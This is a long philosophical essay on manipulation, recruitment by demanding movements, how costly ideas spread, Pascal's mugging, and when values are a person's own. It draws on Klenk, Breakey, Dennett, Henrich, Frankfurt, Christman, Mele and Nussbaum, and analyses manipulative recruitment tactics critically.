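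Manipulation includes trickery and pressure, but also good arguments that someone uses for their effect. Gorin's Candidate Green cares only about global warming, which most voters don't want to hear about. She adopts the policies that poll best, argues well for them, wins, and then works on reducing emissions. Her arguments may all have been sound, but she would have argued for the opposite policies if those had polled better. Defining manipulation as something other than rational persuasion is therefore too simple, because one person may manipulate with the same sound argument that another gives without manipulating anyone.

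A drawback of Klenk's account is that wearing a suit to a job interview probably counts as manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers and the parents of small children manipulate all the time, often without doing anything wrong. This makes "manipulation" a milder charge than most people intend.

### When guilt is warranted

To make Martin feel guilty, the organiser reminds him that his holiday cost $2,000, which would have bought several hundred malaria nets. If Martin did wrong by going, guilt is the fitting response, and the organiser has only said what an honest friend might have said. If he did nothing wrong, guilt doesn't fit the situation, and making him feel it is trickery by the objective test.

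The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for this when it suggests that Irving may not be manipulating Tonya if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. An awkward consequence is that two people could watch a recording of Martin's meeting, agree about every word and motive, and still disagree about whether the organiser manipulated him, because they disagree about what we owe strangers.

Whether Martin's sacrifice was free depends partly on whether he had a duty and failed in it. A good cause isn't enough to establish this, since malaria nets can be an excellent use of money even if taking a holiday isn't wrong. Some of the moral arguments behind effective altruism do imply such duties. If those arguments are right, a good deal of the guilt that looks to outsiders like the result of manipulation is warranted.

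Even warranted guilt should be proportionate and lead to the right remedy. Feeling bad about a $2,000 holiday is no reason to hand over $40,000 before the meeting ends. An organiser who reproaches Martin fairly, then uses his guilt to get him to agree to a much larger demand, has still tricked him.

Whether the reproach is warranted also matters little if the problem is pressure. An organiser who sulks until Martin pays is pressuring him even if he owes the money. On Klenk's account, we would ask whether the organiser cared if the reproach was fair, or would have found a reason to reproach anyone.

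There is usually some evidence about this. An organiser who takes expensive holidays without feeling guilty probably doesn't believe in the standard he is applying to Martin. His response when Martin argues back is also evidence. Someone who thinks the guilt is warranted can say why, and should be willing to hear that Martin spent the holiday looking after his father.

### Fear and the approval of friends

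Fear can be warranted too. A smoker who flinches at a photograph of a diseased lung is afraid of something worth fearing. By contrast, people often treat the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election as a model of political manipulation. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. Noggle doubts that this appeal to fear was deceptive. A defender of the trickery account could reply that it made voters more afraid of Goldwater than the evidence justified. That may be right, but showing it would require judging how much reason voters had to fear him.

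People can manipulate others through fear even when the fear fits the danger. In Gorin's example, officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that will strengthen their own grip on power. Frightened people give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so they hardly examine the law itself. Clara, who gave everything to stop an asteroid, could be manipulated in the same way even if the asteroid were real. The organisers might describe the asteroid accurately but count on her terror to keep her attention on the danger, so that she doesn't ask whether their rocket could reach it.

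Social approval is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation because following other people is often reasonable. If eleven of Martin's friends have each looked into a charity and given it their savings, that is some evidence in its favour. But if only the first friend looked into it and the other ten followed, Martin learns little more from all eleven than from the first. Organisers who ask donors to stand up, and never mention the people who declined, make the evidence look stronger than it is.

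Manipulators might not need to hide anything. More than 900 members of Jim Jones's religious group, the People's Temple, died in Guyana in 1978. Noggle argues that the group exploited the tendency to do as others do, and that this seems clearly manipulative without being deceptive. A member can know why everyone is clapping and still want them to clap for her. The account of manipulation as pressure explains such cases best, especially when the approval comes from the only friends a person has.

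### Telling part of the truth

The wording of a true statement can mislead. Gorin imagines a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to decline a treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, knowing she would have insisted on it if he had said 90% do. More often, people mislead by leaving things out, and they may sincerely believe the conclusion they want others to reach.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, sets out five conditions for this kind of case. Suppose an organiser is raising money for a tutoring programme and knows of a trial that found no benefit. She thinks the trial was unrepresentative, so she doesn't mention it. She manipulates the donor if all of the following hold:

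1. She is trying to persuade the donor that the programme works.
2. She believes that it does work and that this belief is justified.
3. She knows of something true, the trial, that the donor might count as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she worries that it would mislead the donor.
5. The donor has no compelling reason to expect her to leave such things out.

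The fourth condition applies to a speaker who has two minutes and covers what she considers the main points. It applies less to someone who has a whole weekend. The fifth covers people everyone knows are selling something, since a customer can look elsewhere for the drawbacks of a car. It does not cover a friend, or a discussion group that presents itself as a place to follow the evidence. So a movement that prides itself on honest inquiry can manipulate people by leaving out the kind of information a car dealer could leave out without manipulating anyone.

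The trickery account, at least in Noggle's version, fits this case poorly, because the organiser isn't trying to give the donor a false belief. She believes she is protecting him from one. The idea of hidden influence, which failed for peer pressure, fits much better, because the donor can't notice a trial that nobody mentions. Breakey's "sunlight test" is whether a tactic would still work if the persuader were open about it. The organiser's tactic fails this test, because she would not raise much money if she told donors she had left out the trial most likely to put them off.

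Breakey also points out that the resulting belief is fragile. A donor who never heard the case against the programme has no answer to it when they finally hear it, and may well stop trusting the organiser about everything else.

### A recruitment retreat

Movements often hold weekend retreats for people who might join. One might consist of three days of talks and discussions, run by organisers who think the cause is important and want as many people as possible to leave interested in it. The organisers have to decide whom to invite, where to meet and how to spend the time, and each of these decisions can be described in two ways.

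| Decision | Innocent description | Suspicious description |
|---|---|---|
| Invite mainly young people | They are more willing to consider new ideas | They are easier to influence |
| Meet somewhere remote | It is enjoyable and there are few distractions | It takes people away from the friends and routines that steady them |
| Build a community | People feel supported and motivated | Anyone who later changes their mind stands to lose friends |
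| Teach through talks and discussions | People learn well in interested company | Whoever knows the movement's ideas best has the highest status |

Both descriptions can be true of the same weekend. Being open to new ideas and being easy to influence may be the same trait. Young people also appeal to recruiters for more ordinary reasons, because fewer of them have mortgages and they can change careers more easily.

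If manipulation has to bypass reason altogether, the retreat isn't manipulative, because the guests listen to arguments and discuss them. If hidden influence is enough, whether the retreat is manipulative depends on what the guests realise. They may not know that the organisers invited them partly for their age, or how much the good company makes the ideas seem more convincing. The organisers could make much of this influence open by talking about it on the first evening.

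On Noggle's trickery account, sincere organisers do not manipulate their guests as long as they think the guests' new beliefs and enthusiasm are justified. They do manipulate them if they hand out the sign-up forms on Sunday because they know that guests go home that day more confident than the arguments warrant.

The case for manipulation is stronger if we look for pressure. By the second day people have made friends, and the best way to impress them is to understand and accept the movement's ideas. Someone who objects may feel slow or disloyal, and can't go home for the evening to talk it over with a skeptical relative. None of this pressure is severe, but all of it pushes people toward agreement, and the remote site makes it harder to escape.

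For Klenk, it matters why the organisers made each choice. Suppose they learned that guests who attended a retreat in town and slept at home understood the arguments better but joined half as often. Organisers who wanted people to see their reasons would at least consider moving to town. If these organisers wouldn't, they were using the talks as one more way to recruit people, however good the talks were.

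Some non-rational influence is unavoidable, because every event has to happen somewhere and in some company, but this doesn't justify every choice the organisers make. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The organisers have to choose a site, but they can avoid choosing it because it makes people easier to recruit. They can also invite a critic to speak, present the ideas as uncertain, and let people go home before asking them for anything.

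### Manipulation that nobody planned

The organisers may never have thought about any of this or decided to put pressure on anyone. Perhaps they counted the sign-ups after each retreat and kept whatever raised the number, so that over five years they dropped the Saturday debate with a critic, moved to a site farther from the station, and put the sign-up form after the farewell dinner.

Some accounts require the manipulator to intend to lead the target astray, and on those accounts these organisers are not manipulators. Marcia Baron thinks this requirement is too strong. In her view, it is enough that a person aims to get others to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it, even if she is unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't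 consciously intend this.

The problem is more acute with software. A program that tests thousands of versions of a web page and keeps the ones that sell most may end up with tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that manipulation is often the wrong charge against the algorithms that select what people see on social media, because the standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that the algorithms lack. The retreat went through the same process more slowly, but people ran it. They chose to count sign-ups rather than, say, how well guests could explain the main objections a month later, and they could have checked how that choice was changing the programme.

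On Klenk's account, organisers who merely optimise for recruits can manipulate people, because manipulation requires only that they not care whether a method reveals reasons. They deserve less blame than organisers who planned to manipulate. In a large organisation it may also be hard to find anyone to blame, because one volunteer books the site, another arranges the talks and a third makes the chart of sign-ups, and none of them need be careless about their own job. The damage comes from the practice of keeping whatever works, which whoever runs the organisation can change.

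We can also start from the recruit. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way, so it can occur without a manipulator. This is a better way to judge whether a sacrifice is free than looking for culprits. It might even cover ideas that exploit people without an organiser. But we would first have to know what counts as an injustice to a recruit, and people who disagree about the retreat will probably disagree about that too.

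### Can a good cause justify it?

Almost everyone accepts that some manipulation is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. In another example, Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, because we constantly use it in small ways to put nervous people at ease and smooth over awkward moments.

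A movement could use these examples to argue for manipulating people. Facts alone often fail to move people to act. If a little guilt and some peer pressure would get Martin to pay for nets that save several children, his bad evening seems minor by comparison, and refusing to manipulate him looks like putting one's own moral purity ahead of the children's lives.

Breakey replies that in ordinary life we don't think good consequences are enough to justify overriding someone's consent and judgment, though there may be rare exceptions when the stakes are high and time is short. But high-commitment movements tend to believe that their stakes are always high and time is always short, so an exception for emergencies would cover everything they do. People also overrate their own rationality, which makes the organisers' confidence that they are in an emergency weak evidence that they are.

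*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) raises a second problem, a welfarist objection alongside the Kantian one about dignity and autonomy. It points out that a manipulator replaces the choice of the person whose life is at stake with an outsider's, and the outsider probably lacks critical information. The organisers may know nothing about Martin's debts, for example, even if they know a great deal about malaria.

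The case of the abusive partner also gives their argument little support, because Irving was holding Tonya to a decision she had already made, while Martin had decided nothing before the meeting. A closer parallel would be a member who has pledged 10% of her income and asks two friends to nag her if she falls behind. Their nagging would pass the sunlight test because she arranged it.

The interrogator has only minutes and no hope of convincing the terrorist, whereas the organisers could have given Martin the accounts and a month to read them. If he would then have kept his money, he might be selfish, or the case for giving might be weaker than it seemed in that room, and the organisers are badly placed to judge which. Even if they were right to manipulate him, his gift would not be free, just as the interrogator's good reasons do not mean that the terrorist volunteered the location of the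 bomb.

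## Ideas that spread by asking for sacrifice

The retreat organisers who kept whatever raised sign-ups ended up with a programme that pressured guests, though nobody had planned it that way. Something similar can happen to a movement's ideas as members repeat them to newcomers. If members who think one must give everything bring in more recruits than members who think one should give a tenth, most of the movement may come to believe the harsher idea, whether or not it is true or good for them.

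### Memes

The zoologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. Some memes spread better than others because of their features, as some genes do, and Dawkins meant this comparison literally. In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) points out that natural selection requires only variation, copying, and features that make some variants leave more copies than others in a given environment, so it can happen without DNA or even life.

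An idea can spread widely without benefiting the people who hold it. Dennett once caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a song he thought dismal and had never chosen to remember. Chain letters spread partly because they threaten anyone who breaks the chain. Conspiracy theories survive a lack of evidence because believers take its absence as a sign of the conspirators' power. Dennett thinks faith persists in a similar way, by discouraging criticism that might lead people to give it up. But he groups tolerance and free speech with faith, since they too weaken the forces that would otherwise eliminate them.

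Dennett thinks the ideas that spread well are usually also good for us, because humans would not have survived if they had not been better than chance at picking up helpful ones. He counts cooperation, writing and calendars among these. In his view, the theory is worth having only if it explains the exceptions, the ideas that spread well without being good for us.

According to Dawkins, an idea that made people run over cliffs would tend to die out with them, but one that leads people to die for a cause can still spread if a well-publicised martyrdom inspires others to do the same. Self-immolation has spread in this way.

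### The selection argument

Most sacrifices are much smaller than martyrdom, but the same reasoning applies to them:

1. Members of a movement hold different versions of its ideas, and some versions ask for more than others.
2. Recruits mostly take up the version held by whoever recruited them.
3. Visible sacrifice wins converts, so members who give up more bring in more recruits.
4. A costlier version grows faster than a milder one if the extra recruits outnumber the extra members it drives away.
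5. So a costlier version can come to dominate a movement even if it leaves its members worse off.

A demanding movement could grow faster than a mild one even if it loses more members. In an invented example, two versions of a movement start with 1,000 members each. The mild version asks for a tenth of each member's income. Every year it keeps 95% of its members and recruits 10 newcomers for every 100 members, so it grows by 5% a year. The demanding version asks for nearly everything. It keeps only 75% of its members each year but recruits 40 newcomers for every 100, so it grows by 15% a year. After ten years the mild version has about 1,600 members and the demanding one about 4,000.

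By then about 5,100 people have left the demanding version, more than the roughly 4,000 who belong to it. Only about 630 have left the mild one. A visitor to the demanding group would meet its committed members but none of the people who had left.

The demanding version grows faster only because its members recruit quickly. Its average member stays four years and recruits 1.6 people in that time, while the average member of the mild version stays twenty years and recruits two. If potential recruits became scarce and both versions recruited at half their previous rate, the mild version would hold steady, because each year it would lose 5% of its members and recruit as many. The demanding version would lose 25% and recruit only 20%, so it would shrink by 5% a year. On these figures, demanding ideas do best in young movements that still have plenty of outsiders to recruit.

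The example also assumes that sacrifice greatly increases recruitment. A version that loses a quarter of its members every year has to recruit at three times the rate of the mild one to keep pace with it. Whether sacrifice can increase recruitment that much is an empirical question.

### Why sacrifice convinces people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people treat actions involving risk or sacrifice as evidence of what others really believe. People can easily say things they don't believe, so anyone who learns from others risks learning lies. A sensible precaution is to look for what Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions a person would have good reason to avoid if they didn't hold the belief they profess. A stranger's claim that a mushroom is safe to eat is much more convincing if the stranger also eats one.

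Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, apply this to church donations. Churchgoers see a man give money he could have kept, and they conclude that he really expects God to reward him. That makes the belief easier to accept. Once they accept it, giving seems worthwhile to them too, and their own gifts help convince others.

Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom will soon be ill, so people who often eat mushrooms and are still healthy probably know something about them. But when a man puts money in the collection plate at church, nobody sees whether he gets his reward. His gift is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, especially if they came to believe by watching someone else give.

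Much of the evidence for Henrich's account comes from families. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* (Ishii and Watanabe, 2024) used survey answers from 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981 in more than 40 countries and regions. The odds of believing in God were 1.8 times as high for people whose mothers had attended services at least weekly, and 2.9 times as high for people whose fathers had. Among people born in the 1980s, mothers had the stronger association, so the difference between mothers and fathers may not mean much. These are correlations, and parents who go to church every week pass on religion in many other ways. However, an earlier study of Americans found that parents' displays still predicted belief after controlling for how much the people around a child had talked about religion or taught it.

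A campaign to sell solar panels provides better evidence about cause and effect. In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues studied 56 towns in Connecticut, each with a volunteer who encouraged residents to install panels. Volunteers who installed panels themselves through the programme recruited 38% more residents than those who didn't. This doesn't seem to be just because keener volunteers were both more likely to install panels and better at persuading people. The effect remained when the researchers used the fact that some volunteers had roofs unsuitable for panels, which presumably has nothing to do with enthusiasm.

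In a follow-up experiment, participants read about a volunteer and imagined overhearing what he privately thought of solar power. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 4.9 if he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.5 if he had panels but privately didn't believe in them. This fits Henrich's account well, in which the action matters mainly as a clue to the belief.

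Still, a 38% increase is far below the threefold increase that the demanding version needed. If sacrifice raised the mild version's recruitment by 38%, from 10% to 13.8% a year, a more demanding version would grow more slowly than the mild one if it lost more than 8.8% of its members a year. Solar panels are also a poor comparison for life savings, because they usually pay for themselves. A larger sacrifice might impress people more, or it might just convince them that the movement is not for them.

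In *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018) randomly assigned 185 Irish Catholics to read about a clergyman's martyrdom, about sexual abuse by clergy and the Church's complicity, or about cookery. Neither religious story measurably changed their belief in God or their attachment to the Church, although participants whose parents had acted on their religious beliefs were more religious. A single article may be too little to shift a lifelong belief, and people who still called themselves Catholic after two decades of scandal were probably hard to sway in either direction. The experiment also tested people who already believed, not potential converts. But it counts against the idea that hearing of one dramatic sacrifice is usually enough to change belief.

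According to signalling theory, practices that demand sacrifice may also persist because they help members work out whom to trust, since uncommitted people won't make the sacrifice. Brusse and colleagues think both this account and Henrich's could be true, and find very little data that could help distinguish between them. The difference matters for the selection argument because members may be better off if sacrifice gets them reliable friends, whereas on Henrich's account a practice that demands sacrifice can spread even if it gives them nothing in return.

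### Stories that people repeat

Most people hear about a sacrifice from someone else, so it also matters which stories people choose to repeat. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) examined disgusting urban legends. Participants were more willing to pass on the more disgusting legends, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as how true the stories seemed. The researchers then wrote several versions of the same legends, and participants preferred to pass on the most disgusting ones.

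Other emotions seem to help too. Stubbersfield had 120 people read and recall urban legends in chains of three, with each person reading what the one before had remembered. Legends that provoked strong emotion were passed on more accurately, and it made no difference whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

Nobody in these experiments had to give anything up, and repeating a story about a rat is very different from joining a movement. But the results suggest which members outsiders will hear about. A woman who gives away her house and sleeps in the office makes a better story than one who gives 10% by standing order. Even if the second woman is much more typical, a newcomer may think the movement expects people to act like the first.

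### Do people copy ideas at all?

The selection argument assumes that recruits adopt roughly the version they hear. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks this is usually false, because people rebuild ideas instead of copying them. He asks us to imagine a line of people who each copy a drawing from the person before. If the drawing is a meaningless squiggle, the errors pile up until the last copy looks nothing like the first. A five-pointed star survives much better, because each person recognises it and draws a star based mostly on what they already know about stars.

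If Sperber is right, what happens to a demanding idea depends mainly on how people tend to change it. "Give away everything you don't need" is easy to remember as "be generous", which is easier to follow and closer to what most people already think. A movement's demands would then soften as they spread, unless something prevented it.

Movements can keep their ideas from changing as they spread by writing down their rules, asking for signed pledges and correcting members who get the message wrong. A practice such as living in a shared house is also harder to misremember than a doctrine. Robert Boyd and Henrich argued in 2002 that cultural evolution doesn't depend on accurate copying. Sperber's objection weakens the picture of ideas as viruses that jump from one brain to another, but it does less damage to the claim that groups with costly rules can outgrow groups without them.

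### Are people that easy to persuade?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to persuade than theorists of mass influence suppose. He concludes from the evidence that propaganda and political advertising change few minds and work best on people who already agree. People also profess many strange beliefs without doing much about them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child abuse ring. One believer went there with a rifle to free the children, but most did nothing, and some left bad reviews.

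Mercier's view fits quite well with Henrich's, which also assumes that people distrust mere talk. It makes a recruitment rate of 40% a year look high, since people presumably check a claim more carefully when it could cost them their savings. But a group of 1,000 in a city of a million can reach that rate by persuading one resident in 2,500 each year, even if most people have the good sense to reject its claims.

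If recruits are mainly people who already half agreed, they also bring their own reasons. Ines may have worried about malaria for years before she met anyone from the movement. A theory that the movement's ideas simply took hold of her leaves out this earlier concern.

### Good causes spread the same way

The campaign in Connecticut spread a useful technology by means that could also spread a ruinous doctrine. Spreading through sacrifice doesn't discredit an idea, because it would also discredit many good causes, whose early campaigners often give up a lot and whose later members join partly because they admire them. Dennett accepts that his own theory might likewise catch on despite being harmful or die out despite being right.

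The selection argument can weaken one kind of evidence, an idea's popularity. If an idea that asks for sacrifice would have spread equally well whether it was true or false, its popularity is no evidence for or against it, and we have to rely on whatever other evidence there is. Martin might have very little, since he had seen no accounts and knew only that eleven friends had given their savings. Ines had read the accounts, so she would lose almost none of her evidence.

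Evidence for one part of a movement's message may not support the rest. Dennett describes how two memes can travel together and affect each other's chances of spreading. Arthur Sullivan wrote a magnificent ceremonial march, but hardly anyone plays it at weddings because its title is "Behold the Lord High Executioner". A good idea can also help a bad one spread. For example, a group may teach excellent evidence that malaria nets save lives together with a rule that members must hand over their savings on the night they are asked. The evidence about nets is no reason to accept the rule.

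### When the stakes have no limit

Some ideas come with an argument that can justify any demand. Suppose an organiser tells Clara that her $40,000 will save a quadrillion future people, and she thinks there is only a one in a trillion chance that he is right. The expected number of lives saved, which is the number of people multiplied by the probability, is still 1,000, far more than malaria nets would save for the same money. If she lowers the probability to one in a quadrillion, the expected number falls to one. The organiser then says he left out people in some distant galaxies and raises his figure to a quintillion, which brings the expected number back to 1,000.

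Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Whenever Pascal says he doubts it, the mugger promises more. A person can raise the stakes just by naming a bigger number, and it is hard to make one's doubts grow as quickly. The same argument would work if someone asked Clara for her house, her health or her life.

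One proposed limit is to cap how much any outcome can matter. Past a certain point, adding more lives would make almost no difference to what Clara should do, so the organiser could not win the argument by raising the number. The drawback is that she would have to be nearly indifferent between saving a quadrillion people and saving a thousand times as many.

Clara could also ignore very small probabilities. But it is hard to choose a cutoff, and many small chances can add up. If she ignored anything below one in a million, she would ignore a gift that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten million. Yet 10,000 such gifts might together lower it by one in a thousand, which is well worth having.

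The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more targeted answer. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a quadrillion others, so the more people the organiser says depend on Clara, the less likely the claim is to be true. If the probability falls in proportion to the number of people, the organiser gains nothing by claiming a larger number. Yudkowsky worried that this goes too far, because someone who really was in that position could collect a great deal of evidence for it and still have to disbelieve it.

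Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have since argued that every rule that avoids the problem has another serious drawback. They argue that any theory must sometimes give up a sure good for a tiny chance of something vast, sometimes pass up a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or allow that A is better than B and B is better than C without A being better than C.

Clara doesn't have to settle this before she turns the organiser down. There is no more evidence for his story than for the opposite one, in which her $40,000 dooms a quadrillion people, and if she gives both the same probability they cancel out. This reply wouldn't work against a danger for which there is real evidence. Some people think extinction from AI is quite likely, for example, and they aren't being mugged just because the stakes are enormous. Clara would still need to ask how much her own money would reduce the danger,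 since a plan to prevent a likely disaster can still be a bad plan. If the organiser keeps raising the number of people at stake when she hesitates, he is choosing the number for its effect on her, which is manipulation on Klenk's account.

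## Values a person can call their own

Suppose Martin had hardly thought about malaria before he joined the movement. Two years later, he wants to give away his savings more than he wants anything else. Nobody is threatening him or lying to him. He has thought about the gift and approves of his wish to make it. An old school friend says the wish comes from the movement rather than from him, and Martin answers that he has never felt more like himself.

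An account of manipulation might explain what the organisers did wrong over those two years. To decide between Martin and his friend, we also need to know what makes a value someone's own.

### Approving of what one wants

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) gives a late version of his account of what makes a desire a person's own, which he had been developing since 1971. People can step back from their desires and approve or disapprove of them. An addict who hates his craving takes the drug against his will, because he rejects the craving that moves him. On this view, another addict who is just as unable to resist, but has no objection to his craving, acts on a desire of his own.

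In a more disturbing example, a father who loves his son suddenly feels a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but the father recoils from it, and Frankfurt says he doesn't really want to kill his son and doesn't have even a weak reason to. Having a desire only raises the question of whether to accept it. People mostly accept their desires without noticing, and sometimes with weary resignation. Frankfurt thinks that if someone is moved by the desire they want to be moved by, and nothing in them objects, they have as much freedom as anyone can conceive of.

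On Frankfurt's account, the origin of the desire doesn't matter. Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they had helped to form them. Frankfurt replies that people become responsible by accepting attitudes they find in themselves, whatever caused those attitudes. So Martin may be right that he has never been more himself.

If a desire is Martin's because he approves of it, we still have to explain what makes the approval his, and adding a further layer of approval only raises the question again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt eventually answered that a person need only be satisfied with their motives, in the sense of feeling no restlessness or resistance. That stops the regress, but it has the uncomfortable implication that Martin is unfree if a group indoctrinates him carelessly and leaves him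 with doubts, and free if it indoctrinates him thoroughly enough to remove them all.

### Looking at the history

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin adds the condition of "procedural independence", which means that nothing has subverted the person's ability to reflect on their desires. Hypnosis and coercive persuasion subvert this ability, while a good education improves it. If someone decided with a clear head to do whatever a priest or a leader told them, Dworkin would count the resulting life of obedience as their own. This seems right for monks, but he leaves open how to tell the influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it.

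John Christman tried to settle this by asking how the person would respond to the way their desire developed. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes the first condition of Christman's 1991 version, which is that the person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Christman added that the lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits reflection.

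Whether someone resisted acquiring a value is a poor guide to whether it is their own. A girl who cries before every violin lesson may love the violin at thirty. Christman later asked instead whether a person who reflected on how they came by a value would feel alienated from it, as something foreign they wanted to be rid of. The violinist remembers crying and still feels that the music is hers. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes Christman's inclusion of a person's history as his crucial advance on Frankfurt and Dworkin.

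Suppose someone shows Martin a note in which the organisers agreed to fill his weekends to draw him away from his school friends, because members with outside friends gave less. If the note sickens him and his wish to give fades, Christman has good grounds for saying the wish was never fully his. If the note doesn't bother him, the wish seems to pass Christman's test, unless the organisers also trained him not to mind such things.

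In a 1995 book, Mele described a case that challenges all these accounts. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth reviews her new priorities and approves of them completely.

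Ann and Beth now have the same values and approve of them equally, so Frankfurt has to treat them alike. He would probably accept this, since he holds that freedom consists in an inner agreement that causes outside our control, or even chance, could produce. Most people find it very hard to believe that Beth is free. Christman's test does better if Beth is horrified when she hears about the dean. But she might be grateful to him for the extra hours at her desk, and it isn't obvious that anything is inhibiting her reflection, because the brainwashers left her intelligence alone.

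Mele argues that Beth's values are not her own because her manipulators bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and she can't shed the values they gave her. Ann may find her values just as hard to shed, but she used those capacities in acquiring them. Two people can therefore be alike in every present respect and still differ in whether their values are their own.

This works well for a change that happens overnight, but no real movement can bring about such a change. Martin spent two years reading, arguing and going to meetings. He was using his capacities all along, though the organisers had picked his company and his weekends were full. His case falls between Ann's and Beth's, and Mele's account doesn't specify how much bypassing is too much.

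### Education and indoctrination

The obvious objection to all historical accounts is that nobody chooses their upbringing. Ann's parents may have taught her to admire hard work before she could judge whether it was admirable. She couldn't have chosen her first values, because she would have needed other values to choose them by. If a value must originate in a free choice to be a person's own, nobody has any values of their own.

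The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes incompatibilists, who think that we don't govern ourselves if events outside our control determine our motives, and that mind control merely draws attention to this general problem. Frankfurt disagrees. Since no one can design a life from scratch, he thinks self-government depends on a person's present attitude towards their motives.

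Scanlon also mentions the possibility that a desire belongs to someone because of its role in their life, whether or not they adopted it freely. On this view, a value could become a person's own with time. If Beth spends the next forty years writing philosophy, it would be odd to tell her at seventy that her life's work expresses the dean's values and not hers. The dean still wronged her, and she can own the values while holding that against him. The same may be true of someone who has spent forty years in a movement that recruited her unfairly.

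Historical accounts can also accept that people don't choose where their values come from, if they consider how an upbringing affects a person's ability to question it later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this idea, people whose education took away their ability to question their own attitudes would be governed by their "programmers". Parents have to teach a four-year-old to share toys before the child can assess the reasons for sharing, but they can raise the child to be able to assess those reasons at fifteen.

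Suppose two schools teach that everyone should give a tenth of their income to the poor. One also teaches the best objections and accepts that some pupils may remain unconvinced. The other teaches pupils that any doubt they feel is selfishness. At eighteen the pupils give the same amount and offer the same reasons, but if the teaching is mistaken, only those from the first school are likely to find out. The second school has indoctrinated its pupils, even if the teaching is true, because it has given them a way to dismiss every objection before considering it.

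A subtler kind of indoctrination leaves the ability to reason intact but removes the confidence to use it. Some philosophers hold that a point of view is truly a person's own only if they have enough self-respect and self-trust to form it. A member may notice a flaw in the leader's argument but dismiss her objection because she assumes she is too immature to understand the argument.

How much someone has changed is a much worse test. Universities say openly that they want to transform their students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* cites Morton's point that people can enter elite universities with no wish to preserve the elite and graduate as members who protect its interests. Few people call this indoctrination, perhaps because the students are also assigned the elite's critics. But they spend years among people who stand to gain from the same opinions,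 so the difference between a university and Martin's movement may be one of degree.

### The fox and the grapes

People can also lose their old values without anyone teaching them new ones. They form adaptive preferences when they adjust their wants to restricted options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. For Elster, people adjust without being aware of it, and this eases the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and from learning through experience. The fox may well change his mind if the grapes come within reach, but someone who has tasted them and disliked them will still dislike them.

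Olsaretti's Wendy can't leave her fenced city, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there. She may be like the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If she likes the city only because she can't leave, her contentment is poor evidence that it is good for her. Similarly, a movement member whose outside friends have all stopped calling may decide that outsiders are shallow.

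The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women in India. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Vasanti, who stayed for years with an abusive husband and seems to have considered the abuse painful but part of a woman's lot. In a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme came to their village, they had apparently not considered their conditions unhealthy or felt angry about them. Nussbaum concludes that we can't measure justice by how satisfied people are. She relies instead on a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, such as being healthy and safe from violence.

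Serene Khader agrees that some preferences formed under deprivation are bad for the people who hold them, but she doubts that their values are usually distorted. A wife who eats last and least may know exactly how hungry she is, and also that she depends on her husband's family and can't risk offending them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes Khader's aim as treating oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among limited options. Khader would intervene by deliberating with the women themselves. Part of her test for a harmful adaptive preference is whether they would probably change it under better conditions.

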